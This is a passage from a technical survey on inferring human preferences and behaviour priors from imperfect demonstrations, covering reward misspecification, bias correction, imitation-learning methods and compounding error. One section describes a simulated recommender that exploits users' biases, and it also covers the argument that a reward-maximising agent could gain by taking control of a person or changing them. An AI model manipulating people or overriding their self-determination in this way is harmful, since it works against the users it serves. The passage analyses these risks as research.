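No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small mistake in the model causes. Hong and colleagues reached both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer.

In the worst case, an arbitrarily small difference between how a person is assumed to behave and how they actually behave can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, a driver might strongly favour one exact steering angle. This preference affects such a narrow range of angles that it hardly changes the driver's overall behaviour. But if the record contains that angle, the observer may need a badly wrong reward to explain it. Hong and colleagues prove that such a quirk exists for any set of recorded actions, provided the actions can vary continuously. They doubt that it would often occur by accident, since it has to match the record precisely.

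The optimistic answer assumes a condition called strong log-concavity, which rules out such quirks. Roughly, it means that increasing the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. If both the person and the model satisfy it, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most (2/c) × KL(person ‖ model). Here c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the KL divergence is averaged over the situations the person meets. Improving the model then lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

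Hong and colleagues tested this with recordings of 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. People tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and gradually moved it towards the human policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model got closer. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one reward fits the data best, which sets aside much of the ambiguity in real cases.

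Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject both that assumption and the measure of error. Two reward functions can be numerically very close and still lead to opposite behaviour, as when one gives 0.001 for sparing the flowers and the other gives −0.001. Skalse and Abate therefore remove differences that do not affect how a reward ranks policies and rescale what is left. They then measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for exact opposites.

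They find that, by this measure, very mild errors in the model of a person can lead to very large errors in the reward. For example, suppose 51% of noisily rational walkers go round the patch, which implies that they slightly prefer to. If a small bias, such as a habit of keeping left, changes the figure to 49%, the inferred preference reverses and the distance is 1, the maximum. The reversal matters little if people really are almost indifferent, but it matters a lot if they care a great deal about the flowers and mostly walk without looking. We cannot tell from the film which is true.

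The two papers are compatible because reward inference degrades gently under Hong and colleagues' conditions but can fail badly without them. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has established whether real people satisfy the log-concavity condition. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who wrongly assumes it holds could infer a terrible reward function without knowing.

### Mistakes that reveal more

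Chan and colleagues found that a biased person's behaviour can reveal more about preferences than a perfectly rational person's, if the observer models the bias correctly. A rational person may do the same thing for many different reasons, and a bias can show which reason applies.

In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic and may care more or less about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars regardless of how much speed matters. A driver who plans three steps ahead does the same if speed matters little, but tries to overtake by leaving the road if it matters a lot. Identifying the driver's reward with certainty from four equally likely candidates would provide log 4, or about 1.39, units of information. The short-sighted driver's behaviour provided 0.70 units, and the far-sighted driver's provided 0.004.

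Mistakes made while learning can reveal preferences in the same way. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, imagine someone choosing between two actions that each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. A person who knows these odds has no reason to favour either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer, whereas a person who is still learning tends to repeat an action that has just produced the fruit they like.

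The benefit depends on having a suitable model. In a grid with 25 possible rewards, Giles and Chan's observer initially gave the true one a 4% probability. When the observer assumed that the learner had finished learning, this probability had barely risen after 181 attempts. Recognising that the person was still learning usually helped a lot, even if the details were wrong. Chan and colleagues likewise found that identifying the right kind of bias, without its exact strength, was often much better than assuming random errors.

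These people were simulated, and each had one known bias. Real walkers have several biases at once, and nobody labels those biases. Mistakes that reveal preferences also don't improve a behaviour prior, because it copies them.

### The danger of knowing people's biases

A model of human error can also help a system exploit people. Gorman and Armstrong argue that knowing people's biases makes a system more dangerous than knowing their values does. A system that knows only what people value has to offer them something they want, while one that knows only their biases can get its way by exploiting those biases.

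They illustrate this with a simulated service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and earns a point if the user watches to the end. Five features of each video relate to the user's preferences, and another five, such as cliffhangers, relate to the user's biases. The probability of watching to the end is

exp(−Δ<sub>R</sub>² − Δ<sub>p</sub>²),

where Δ<sub>R</sub> is the distance between the video and the user's preferences and Δ<sub>p</sub> is the distance between the video and the user's biases. The benefit to the user is 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>², compared with 0 for doing something else, so only preferences count towards it.

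A service given users' preferences and biases got them to finish about 77% of videos but left them worse off by 2.4 points a day. A service that always picked the video users would most prefer got them to finish about 46% and left them better off by 3 points. Among services given partial information and designed to maximise completed videos, the one given only preferences did the least harm at first, and the one given only biases did the most. As they learned from users' behaviour, both approached the loss of 2.4 points.

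The simulation supports a narrower conclusion than Gorman and Armstrong's. Knowing users' biases led the service to harm them because its goal was to get them to complete videos. The service that benefited users also had full information about their preferences, and knowing their biases would not have changed its choice. In practice, though, engineers may have to teach a system about biases before they get its goal right, and the system could do harm in the meantime.

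Gorman and Armstrong recommend teaching systems human values directly, instead of teaching them about human biases and having them deduce values from behaviour. But someone who has only recordings of behaviour cannot follow this advice, because working out values from behaviour requires a model of the biases. They would need other evidence, such as people's answers to questions about their values, which are also biased.

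Even a system that has correctly inferred a person's preferences could have a reason to interfere with that person. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an imperfectly rational person gets less of what they want than a perfectly rational one would. An agent that maximises the person's inferred reward could therefore score higher by taking control or by changing the person. Their model does not include a value for self-determination, so it does not penalise either action.

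### Whether there is a preference to find

All of this work assumes that people have a definite preference for an observer to recover, but some evidence suggests otherwise. The order of questions in a survey affects how people describe their own values. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If people construct some preferences only when a question comes up, a film of their earlier behaviour cannot contain those preferences, and what a person would want on reflection may depend on how the reflection goes.

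In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the ideas that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI systems should aim to satisfy the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. They propose that a system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Under this proposal, the delivery robot should keep off the seedlings because couriers shouldn't drive over flowerbeds, and it would matter much less whether the walkers were thinking of flowers or shoes.

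*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that a preference only ranks options, such as going round over going across, and does not record the reason. It also argues that preferences mix values with other influences. Economists have tried to separate the two, for example by disregarding choices people make while addicted or by correcting preferences for bias. The paper says that every such correction brings in a judgement about what is good for people that the preferences do not supply. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that observation has to be combined with normative assumptions.

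A defender of preferences can accept that conclusion and still reply that standards depend on preferences. People negotiating what a courier robot may do will argue for what they want. Their agreement will not cover every case. If it has a rule about flowerbeds but none about a child's chalk drawing on the path, someone has to ask whom the flowerbed rule was meant to protect before deciding what the robot should do. Many preferences are also stable enough to be useful. For example, almost everyone prefers not to be run over, regardless of the order in which questions are asked. The objection is strongest for choices that people have not thought about, or where their interests conflict.

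If standards belong to roles, the choice of demonstrators matters more. A designer might film couriers instead of people walking to a bus stop, since couriers' habits partly reflect what others accept from them. But couriers also ride on pavements and block driveways when they are late, so even with a prior fitted to their behaviour, someone would have to decide which of their habits meet the standard.

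## Can the flaws in demonstrations be corrected?

Engineers can correct flaws in demonstrations when different people make different mistakes, because the majority will do correctly what any one person gets wrong. If everyone makes the same mistake, adding demonstrations from more people doesn't correct it and makes it look more intentional.

Suppose three people each choose between two routes, and each picks the right one 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and with five people this rises to 83.7%. But if they all rely on the same out-of-date map and always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many people vote. If each person is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, voting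 lowers accuracy, and a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

### Copying a crowd and following its majority

A model trained by behaviour cloning on the three people's choices reproduces the mixture of those choices rather than the majority choice, so it is right 70% of the time whether or not their errors are independent. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model which reproduces the average of several experts cannot outperform the best of them, as long as all the experts face the same situations.

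Engineers get the majority's choice by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its actions are. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near zero the model almost always takes the most likely action.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained language models on the written moves of games by human players below a chosen rating, without giving the models board positions or the rules. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

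Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised one model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and blunder in different positions.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the moves in that dataset were more alike in common positions. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. If so, 1500-rated players may make many of the same mistakes, which a vote cannot remove.

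*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a case where the experts' errors were independent. The researchers invented a large set of facts, gave each simulated expert a copy with many facts randomly altered, and trained a language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. The right answer usually gets the most votes because about 20 experts agree on it, while the rest are spread over many wrong answers.

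Abreu and colleagues doubt that real errors scatter like this, because people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions. They found that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. In the park, this would help if most walkers on wet days were regulars, who know which paths flood.

Lowering the temperature of a behaviour prior can make the delivery robot much less likely to cross the flowerbed. At τ = 0.5, the prior's probability of crossing falls from 5% to 0.28%. The robot's probability then falls from 12.5% to 0.75% at β = 4, and from 74% to 13% at β = 1.

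The same change strengthens bad habits that most people share. If 60% of walkers cut across a newly seeded lawn, the adjusted prior gives cutting across a probability of 69%. The change also makes unpopular destinations harder to reach. If 50% of people at a fork head for the bus stop, 30% for the playground and 20% for the café, the adjusted prior gives the café branch only 10.5%, so the penalty for always taking it rises from 1.6β to about 2.3β. In chess, a strong program can check whether the most common move is good, but the designer of the delivery robot has no such check.

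### Weighting the better demonstrations

Engineers can also give some records more weight than others. Sagheb and Losey show that several methods of this kind minimise the same loss,

−Σ c(s, a) log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the recorded actions and c, between 0 and 1, is the confidence that an action was a good one. Ordinary cloning sets every c to 1. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 people go round the flowerbed and 50 cross it. If each crossing gets a confidence of 0.2, the 50 crossings count as 10, and the fitted probability of crossing falls from 5% to about 1%.

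The confidences are hard to obtain. One method trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrations that someone has marked as expert from the rest. It assumes that the marked demonstrations are good and that bad behaviour looks different from them. If the walkers marked as expert also cut across the seeded lawn, the method gives that habit full weight.

Sasaki and Yamashina (2020) avoid marking by using the clone's probabilities as confidences and retraining. In the park example, the first round of reweighting lowers the chance of crossing to 0.28% and the second to 0.015%. This amounts to a majority vote in stages, and it relies on the most common action in each state being the right one.

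Other methods estimate how skilled each person is. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) uses a version of the noisily rational model in which a person's skill is how reliably they choose the better action. The robot starts with a belief over combinations of reward and skill and updates it by Bayes' rule after each demonstration.

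Observing a person make several kinds of choice helps separate their skill from their preferences. Suppose Ann and Ben both go round the flowerbed 60% of the time. Between two gravel paths that differ only in length, Ann takes the shorter one 95% of the time and Ben takes it 60% of the time. If both care equally about taking the shorter path, the model gives going round the flowers 0.14 times the weight of taking the shorter path for Ann, and equal weight for Ben. Ben is careless in both kinds of choice, so the times he walks through the flowerbed are weak evidence that he does not care about flowers.

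Carreno-Medrano and colleagues report that, in simulations, their model's errors were about a hundred times smaller on average than when they made wrong assumptions about people's preferences and skill. However, the model uses one number for skill and treats mistakes as random, so someone who makes the same mistake every time will look like an expert with a different goal.

The ILEED method estimates each person's skill separately in different states, and treats consistent behaviour as a sign of skill. It requires information about who gave each demonstration, which a film of a crowd may not show. When Sagheb and Losey tested a simplified version without this information, their air hockey robot stayed near its starting position and often missed the puck.

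### Extrapolating from a ranking

An agent can learn from ranked demonstrations to do better than any of them, whereas weighting methods choose among things people did. Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX in 2019, which starts with demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It learns a reward that scores the better demonstration in each pair higher, using the same kind of loss that Liu and colleagues used to compare human play with an agent's play. An agent then maximises this reward.

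Suppose three walkers crush ten, five and two flowers, and someone ranks the walks with fewer crushed flowers higher. A reward that falls with every crushed flower fits this ranking. A robot that maximises this reward will crush none, even though every walker crushed some.

This assumes that whatever improves from the worst walk to the best keeps improving beyond the best. It also assumes that the learned reward captures the right difference between the walks. If the walkers who crushed fewer flowers also walked more slowly, the reward might be higher for walking slowly, and the robot might barely move.

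D-REX, a later method from the same group, creates the ranking automatically. It adds increasing amounts of randomness to a clone's actions and ranks the noisier attempts lower. This ranking is reasonable if the clone is roughly competent, because random actions usually make it perform worse. But randomness also disrupts bad habits. If every walker cuts across the seeded lawn, the noisier, lower-ranked attempts will do so less consistently, and D-REX may learn to reward crossing it.

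### Looking for the intended action

Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, assumes that a person may have intended any action within a distance Δ of the one they took. It then looks for a policy that acts confidently while staying within that distance of each demonstrated action. Neural networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar states, so the method favours a simple policy that explains many demonstrations at once.

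Suppose a person steers a robot three times from nearly the same position and turns it by 10°, 14° and 30°. With Δ = 10°, the sets run from 0° to 20°, from 4° to 24° and from 20° to 40°. A policy that always turns 20° lies within all three and achieves the lowest loss, although the person never turned exactly 20°. But if a faulty joystick shifts every turn 10° to the left, the learned turn also shifts by 10°. Counter-BC assumes that errors are small and that the intended behaviour is simple, and a constant shift is consistent with both assumptions.

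Twenty people demonstrated three simulated tasks and then steered a robot arm to play air hockey. Averaged over each simulated task, Counter-BC beat plain cloning by 10% at crossing an intersection with another car, 39% at balancing a pole, and 2,370% at a car racing game. The racing figure is so large mostly because plain cloning performed very poorly. In air hockey, the robot hit the puck significantly more often with Counter-BC than with the three other methods tested. On an existing set of demonstrations by six other people, Counter-BC beat plain cloning by 21%.

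The designer has to choose Δ, and if it is too large, the policy becomes too simple and can do worse than plain cloning. Sagheb and Losey also warn that the policy may always pass an obstacle on the right when the demonstrators used both sides. If the demonstrators have different goals, the policy may learn only one, so Sagheb and Losey suggest sorting demonstrations by intent first.

Counter-BC is better at correcting small errors in movement than bad decisions. Going round the flowerbed and walking through it require quite different actions, so a small radius around one will not include the other. Its training also pushes policies towards confidence, and if engineers use a nearly certain policy as a behaviour prior, KL-regularised training can become unstable.

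### Removing the limits of the controls

A skilled person can give a poor demonstration because of the equipment. Some joysticks move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so a movement the arm could make in one sweep becomes a series of steps. *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method that learns from the states people passed through and ignores their actions.

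Li and colleagues give a state k steps before the goal a value of δ<sup>k</sup>, where δ is between 0 and 1. The robot earns reward by moving to states with higher values. An earlier version of this idea pushed the value of states outside the demonstrations towards zero, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead fill in values for these states. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path ten steps from the goal and rejoins it three moves later, four steps from the goal. The method treats the two states in between as eight and six steps away, so the robot earns reward for taking the shortcut.

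On a real robot arm, this reduced the time to pick up and place an object from 100 seconds with behaviour cloning to 12 seconds. In a simulated maze, the method succeeded in every trial, while behaviour cloning succeeded in 12%. A ranking method that builds on added noise failed to learn a successful policy in a block-pushing task. Its assumption did not hold because these demonstrators were already doing the best their controls allowed.

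In another test, the demonstrators could move in only four directions, so they went along the top of a grid and then down its right side. The robot could also move diagonally and learned to cut straight across. In the park, this shortcut would take it through the flowerbed. Li and colleagues assume that people take longer routes only because of their controls. If people were avoiding something, the method can remove deliberate detours along with clumsy ones.

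### Asking people to compare

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot perform. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) therefore combines demonstrations with questions. Its method, DemPref, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and uses the demonstrations to form a rough initial probability distribution over the weights. The person then chooses the better of two possible routes, and DemPref uses that choice to update the distribution.

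Suppose one demonstration leaves the robot 60% confident that its owner cares about flowers. The robot then shows the owner a short route through the flower bed and a longer route around it. Under the model, an owner who cares would choose the longer route 90% of the time, and one who does not would choose it 20% of the time. If the owner chooses the longer route, the robot's confidence rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or 87%.

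People have to be able to answer the questions. Most could not say whether they would rather merge into traffic at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which avoids choices that people would struggle to tell apart. In user studies, people found these questions easier than those from an earlier method.

In simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions were as informative as 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration. However, in a robot arm task that was hard to demonstrate, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one, because poor demonstrations made the robot more confident in the wrong reward.

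Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways. One method used inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations, and the other used one demonstration and 15 questions. In a changed setting, they thought the robot did the task better after training with questions. After training only on demonstrations, the robot often put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle, and in many cases it did not try to reach its goal. People did not find the questions easier than demonstrations, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to prepare each question.

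Comparisons can also reveal preferences that people's own behaviour does not show. Bıyık and colleagues cite research by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. A prior cloned from their driving would not capture this preference. DemPref can learn it only if the designer includes features such as speed and distance to other cars.

Comparisons can also provide the confidences used to weight demonstrations. In *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024) learn a reward from comparisons and give each demonstration a weight that grows exponentially with its total reward. They do not train the agent directly on this reward, because a reward learned from a few comparisons may be inaccurate for new behaviour. During training, they add some of the agent's best attempts to the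 demonstrations. With few comparisons, their method performed 73.2% better on average than the alternatives on simulated movement tasks.

### Marking good and bad actions

Comparing two routes can show which is better, but not whether either is acceptable. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, Poole and Lee (2026) instead ask a person to watch replays of imperfect demonstrations and mark actions as good or bad. They use these marks to add a penalty to an existing imitation method. With their usual settings, the penalty for an action marked bad is the probability that the policy takes it, multiplied by log 10 (about 2.3). When an action is marked good, the penalty applies to every other action in that state.

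In the park, a clone crosses the flowerbed 5% of the time. If someone marks crossing as bad and the penalty applies whenever the policy trains at that spot, minimising the combined loss reduces the crossing rate to about 1.5%.

Poole and Lee tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that record when an agent breaks a safety rule. They defined misalignment as the share of steps on which the agent broke a rule. In a navigation task, people provided up to 50 good demonstrations along an approved path. They also provided 50 bad ones that circled the goal without reaching it, and one person marked these. The feedback reduced misalignment by up to 92% on one path and 67% on another. It helped less on the second path because the bad demonstrations contained little behaviour worth keeping.

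The largest reduction, 98%, was for a simulated swimmer that had to stay below a speed limit. Trained programs produced the demonstrations, and automated feedback marked the same speed violations that the test counted. This result shows how well the method works when feedback is accurate. The results with human feedback are better evidence of what it can do for people.

Negative marks produced most of the benefit. In the navigation task, performance fell as the researchers removed feedback, and with marks on only 20% of the imperfect demonstrations, the method did barely better than with none. Someone filming thousands of walkers would therefore need to mark many of the recordings.

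### Correcting the agent and explaining its mistakes

In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a person watches a short stretch of the agent's own behaviour, picks a step and indicates a better action. These corrections can therefore cover states that the demonstrators never reached, where the errors of an agent that imitates them can build up.

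The agent also learns from a proxy reward. Training adjusts its estimated values until the suggested action scores higher than every other action by at least a fixed margin. Suppose the robot values driving through the flowers at 5 and going round at 4, and the margin is 1. After someone suggests going round, the loss is (5 + 1) − 4 = 2, and it reaches zero once the robot values going round at least 1 higher than driving through.

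Jiang and colleagues labelled at most 1% of the agent's steps. Most of the corrections came from trained programs. In the video game *Boxing*, the agent scored 2 points with the proxy reward alone and 21–25 with corrections alone. It scored 62 with both, close to the 66 scored by the program that supplied the corrections. The method still worked well when up to about a quarter of the corrections were random.

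In a small study with human corrections, the agent learned to overtake quickly on a simulated motorway. It still crashed in 22% of drives, which is a poor safety record but clearly better than the 41% for a policy cloned from the corrections alone.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the two signals can compensate for each other because they are probably wrong in different situations. This may not be true in the park. If the reward measures only speed and the person correcting the robot also cuts across new lawns, both signals favour crossing them.

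A correction gives a better action but doesn't explain what was wrong with the original one. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each recorded action a short text describing progress on the task, whether the action was good and how the agent should move. They train a language model to predict this text from a state and an action. They then train the agent to choose actions for which the model gives a high probability to the text written for the expert's action.

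Their agents outperformed other imitation methods on eight simulated tasks, including parking a car and pushing two blocks to separate targets. But a program wrote the texts, using rules the researchers had designed for each task. The experiments show that detailed descriptions can help an agent learn, but did not test whether ordinary people's criticisms are accurate or complete enough. Someone who can write a rule for recognising trampled flowers could also change the reward to penalise trampling them.

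### Which flaws remain

None of these methods repairs every flaw that a demonstration can have.

| Flaw | What can repair it | What the repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Majority votes, nearby intended actions | Errors in different directions |
| Lack of skill | Skill estimates, rankings, comparisons, corrections | Someone or something that can recognise better behaviour |
| Physical constraint | Rewards for progress, comparisons | Knowing that the controls caused the detour |
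| Systematic bias | Comparisons, marks, corrections | Judges who do not share the bias |
| False beliefs | Marks, corrections | Judges who know the facts |
| Different aims | Sorting demonstrations by aim | Knowing what each person was trying to do |

A second signal helps most when demonstrations are systematically biased, because an agent cannot tell a bias from a preference by observing behaviour alone. Alice gives in to temptation when she walks past the donut shop. If someone asks her at home to compare two walks, she may choose the one that ends at the vegetarian café. But the comparison will not correct a bias that also affects her judgement at home.

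Correcting demonstrations also does not guarantee a better behaviour prior. DemPref and the ranking methods produce a reward, which engineers would have to turn into a policy before using it as a prior. The other methods mostly produce a policy, but researchers tested each policy on the task it was trained for, not on whether it could restrain another agent with a different goal.

Every method can fail to correct a false belief if nobody involved knows the truth. Suppose the gardeners have sown seeds in a patch of bare soil without putting up a sign. Walkers cross it, people comparing two routes prefer the shorter one across it, and nobody marks the crossing as bad. The designer would have to ask a gardener to find out about the seeds.

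## What happens when the new task leads to unfamiliar situations?

When a new task leads an agent into unfamiliar situations, its behaviour prior has to extrapolate and can be badly wrong. Suppose the film of the park ends at the bus stop, but the delivery robot's house lies beyond it, past a pond that no filmed walker went near. The fitted policy π<sub>0</sub> still gives a probability to every action beside the pond, because a neural network returns an output for any input. The KL penalty applies to those probabilities in the same way as to ones learned from thousands of filmed walks.

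### How small errors build up

A clone can reach unfamiliar situations even on the task that people demonstrated. If it has a 1% chance at each step of making an error that takes it outside the situations they covered, only 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of its 100-step runs will stay within them. In the other runs, the clone has no examples of how to recover, because the demonstrators were never in those situations. Researchers call this compounding error.

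*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the damage can grow with the square of the run's length. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert meets, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of later steps that an early error can spoil.

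For example, if a clone has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step and never recovers, a 100-step run contains 4.9 spoiled steps on average, and a 200-step run contains 18.8, nearly four times as many. If the clone recovered immediately after each error, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Engineers train a clone on the expert's demonstrations and let it run. The expert then gives the right action for each situation the clone reached, including those it reached by mistake. The engineers add these answers to the data, train a new clone on all of it, and repeat.

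With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to about uTε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself meets, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If an error is irreversible, as when the robot drives into the pond, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

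Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. An agent trained simply to copy a human player kept falling off, and more laps of demonstration did not help, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger and one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained simply to copy the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further away, so its demonstrations never showed how to get free.

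The robot enters unfamiliar places because its reward favours a different destination. Errors in the behaviour prior don't take it there, since the prior doesn't control the robot. DAgger's idea of collecting data where the trained robot goes is still useful. The designer could run the robot in simulation, show people the views beside the pond, and ask what they would do there. This is less convenient than filming people, and their answers may differ from what they would actually do.

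### When the length of the run stops mattering

The quadratic bound describes a worst case. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that a different training loss can remove the dependence on run length when the agent chooses from separate actions, such as left and right. Maximum-likelihood fitting, the usual way to fit a behaviour prior, already minimises this loss.

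Their result has two main conditions. The total loss over a run must stay within a fixed range, however long the run is, and the policy must not become harder to learn as runs get longer. A rough calculation shows why these conditions help. If the same policy applies at every step, n demonstrations of T steps give nT examples of it, and the error rate might be about c/(nT), where c depends on how complicated the policy is. The chance of an error anywhere in a run is then about T × c/(nT) = c/n. If an error can raise a run's total loss by at most 1, the expected loss from errors is at most about c/n, which does not depend on T.

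This is reassuring for a robot that copies people on their own task, but not for one with another destination, because c/n measures errors only on the routes people took.

Steering angles and motor speeds are harder to imitate than separate actions, because a clone can never match them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a stable physical system, where disturbances die away. This happens because a small error by the clone changes the situation, and the clone then makes a larger error in the new situation. If the error doubles at each step, one millimetre becomes about a metre after ten steps. The paper finds that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations avoid this growth.

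Another remedy is action chunking, in which the robot commits to several actions at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares it with a policy that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on past states. In theory, both reduce error growth by the same amount, and they performed comparably in the experiments. Errors can still grow exponentially with either method. An error that doubles at every step grows about a million times over 20 steps. With chunks of five actions, the paper's lower limit on that growth is 6<sup>4</sup>, or about 1,300 times, ignoring constants.

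### Learning a cue in place of the reason

A clone can also predict people's actions from something that merely accompanies them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that turns on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that receives images of the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. Its predictions match the recordings very well, because the light and the braking nearly always occur together. On the road, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is hidden, the same kind of network learns to respond to the pedestrian.

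Testing on more recordings of the same people will not reveal this mistake, because those recordings contain the misleading cue too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared clones with and without information about the car's recent path. The clone with this information predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38, although both collision counts varied widely.

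The car's recent path is misleading because it shows what the driver has just done. Suppose a walker takes 20 steps and turns only once, midway, to avoid a flowerbed. The rule "repeat the last action" predicts 17 of the 19 later steps correctly, but a robot that follows it never turns. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this as the most frequent form of causal confusion. The paper proposes training the clone against a second model that tries to predict the misleading cue.

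A change of task exposes such mistakes because the cue and the reason no longer occur together. Suppose every flowerbed in the film has a white kerb, and the fitted prior discourages crossing white kerbs. This protects the flowers on the way to the bus stop. Beyond the pond, the flowerbeds have no kerb, but the loading bay that the robot must enter has a white one. The prior now lets the robot drive over the flowers and penalises it for crossing the kerb to reach the house.

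De Haan and colleagues look for the right cues by experiment. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can act as many different policies. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, so they estimate a separate contribution for each input instead of testing every subset. To choose between the policies, they either run them and compare total rewards, or ask an expert about the situations where the policies disagree most.

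On two simple control tasks, comparing rewards identified the right inputs within tens of runs. Asking an expert also helped on those tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, but it did not work on Atari video games.

For a behaviour prior, however, choosing by reward could remove what the designer wants. If the delivery robot's reward depends only on speed, the policy that cannot detect flowers will score best. The designer would have to ask people instead, even though this worked less well in the experiments.

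### Certainty without evidence

In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues show that common priors give more certain predictions further from the demonstration data. A prior that gave uncertain predictions in unfamiliar situations would do limited harm, because the penalty for departing from it there would be weak.

They study robots whose actions are continuous numbers, such as the force on a joint. The prior is usually a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean μ<sub>0</sub> and a standard deviation σ<sub>0</sub> that a neural network computes for each state. If the agent's policy is also Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

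KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>) = log(σ<sub>0</sub>/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ<sub>0</sub>)²]/(2σ<sub>0</sub>²) − 1/2.

The part that matters most here is (μ − μ<sub>0</sub>)²/(2σ<sub>0</sub>²), the penalty for choosing a different average action. With the two means one unit apart, it changes as follows:

| Standard deviation of the prior, σ<sub>0</sub> | Penalty term |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 |

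The disagreement between the agent and the prior is the same in each row, and only the prior's certainty changes. At the bottom of the table, hardly any task reward could outweigh the penalty.

Maximum-likelihood fitting makes σ<sub>0</sub> match the variation in people's actions where there are demonstrations, but it doesn't constrain σ<sub>0</sub> elsewhere. When Rudner and colleagues fitted a prior to demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door, they found that the variance, σ<sub>0</sub>², was small along the demonstrated paths and nearly zero away from them, where it kept shrinking as training continued.

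To isolate the effect, the researchers changed only the variance of a prior whose average actions were fairly good, reaching 60% of the best performance. As they lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalties and training updates grew enormously, and the agent learned more slowly or stopped learning. At even lower variances, the numbers became too large for the computer to handle.

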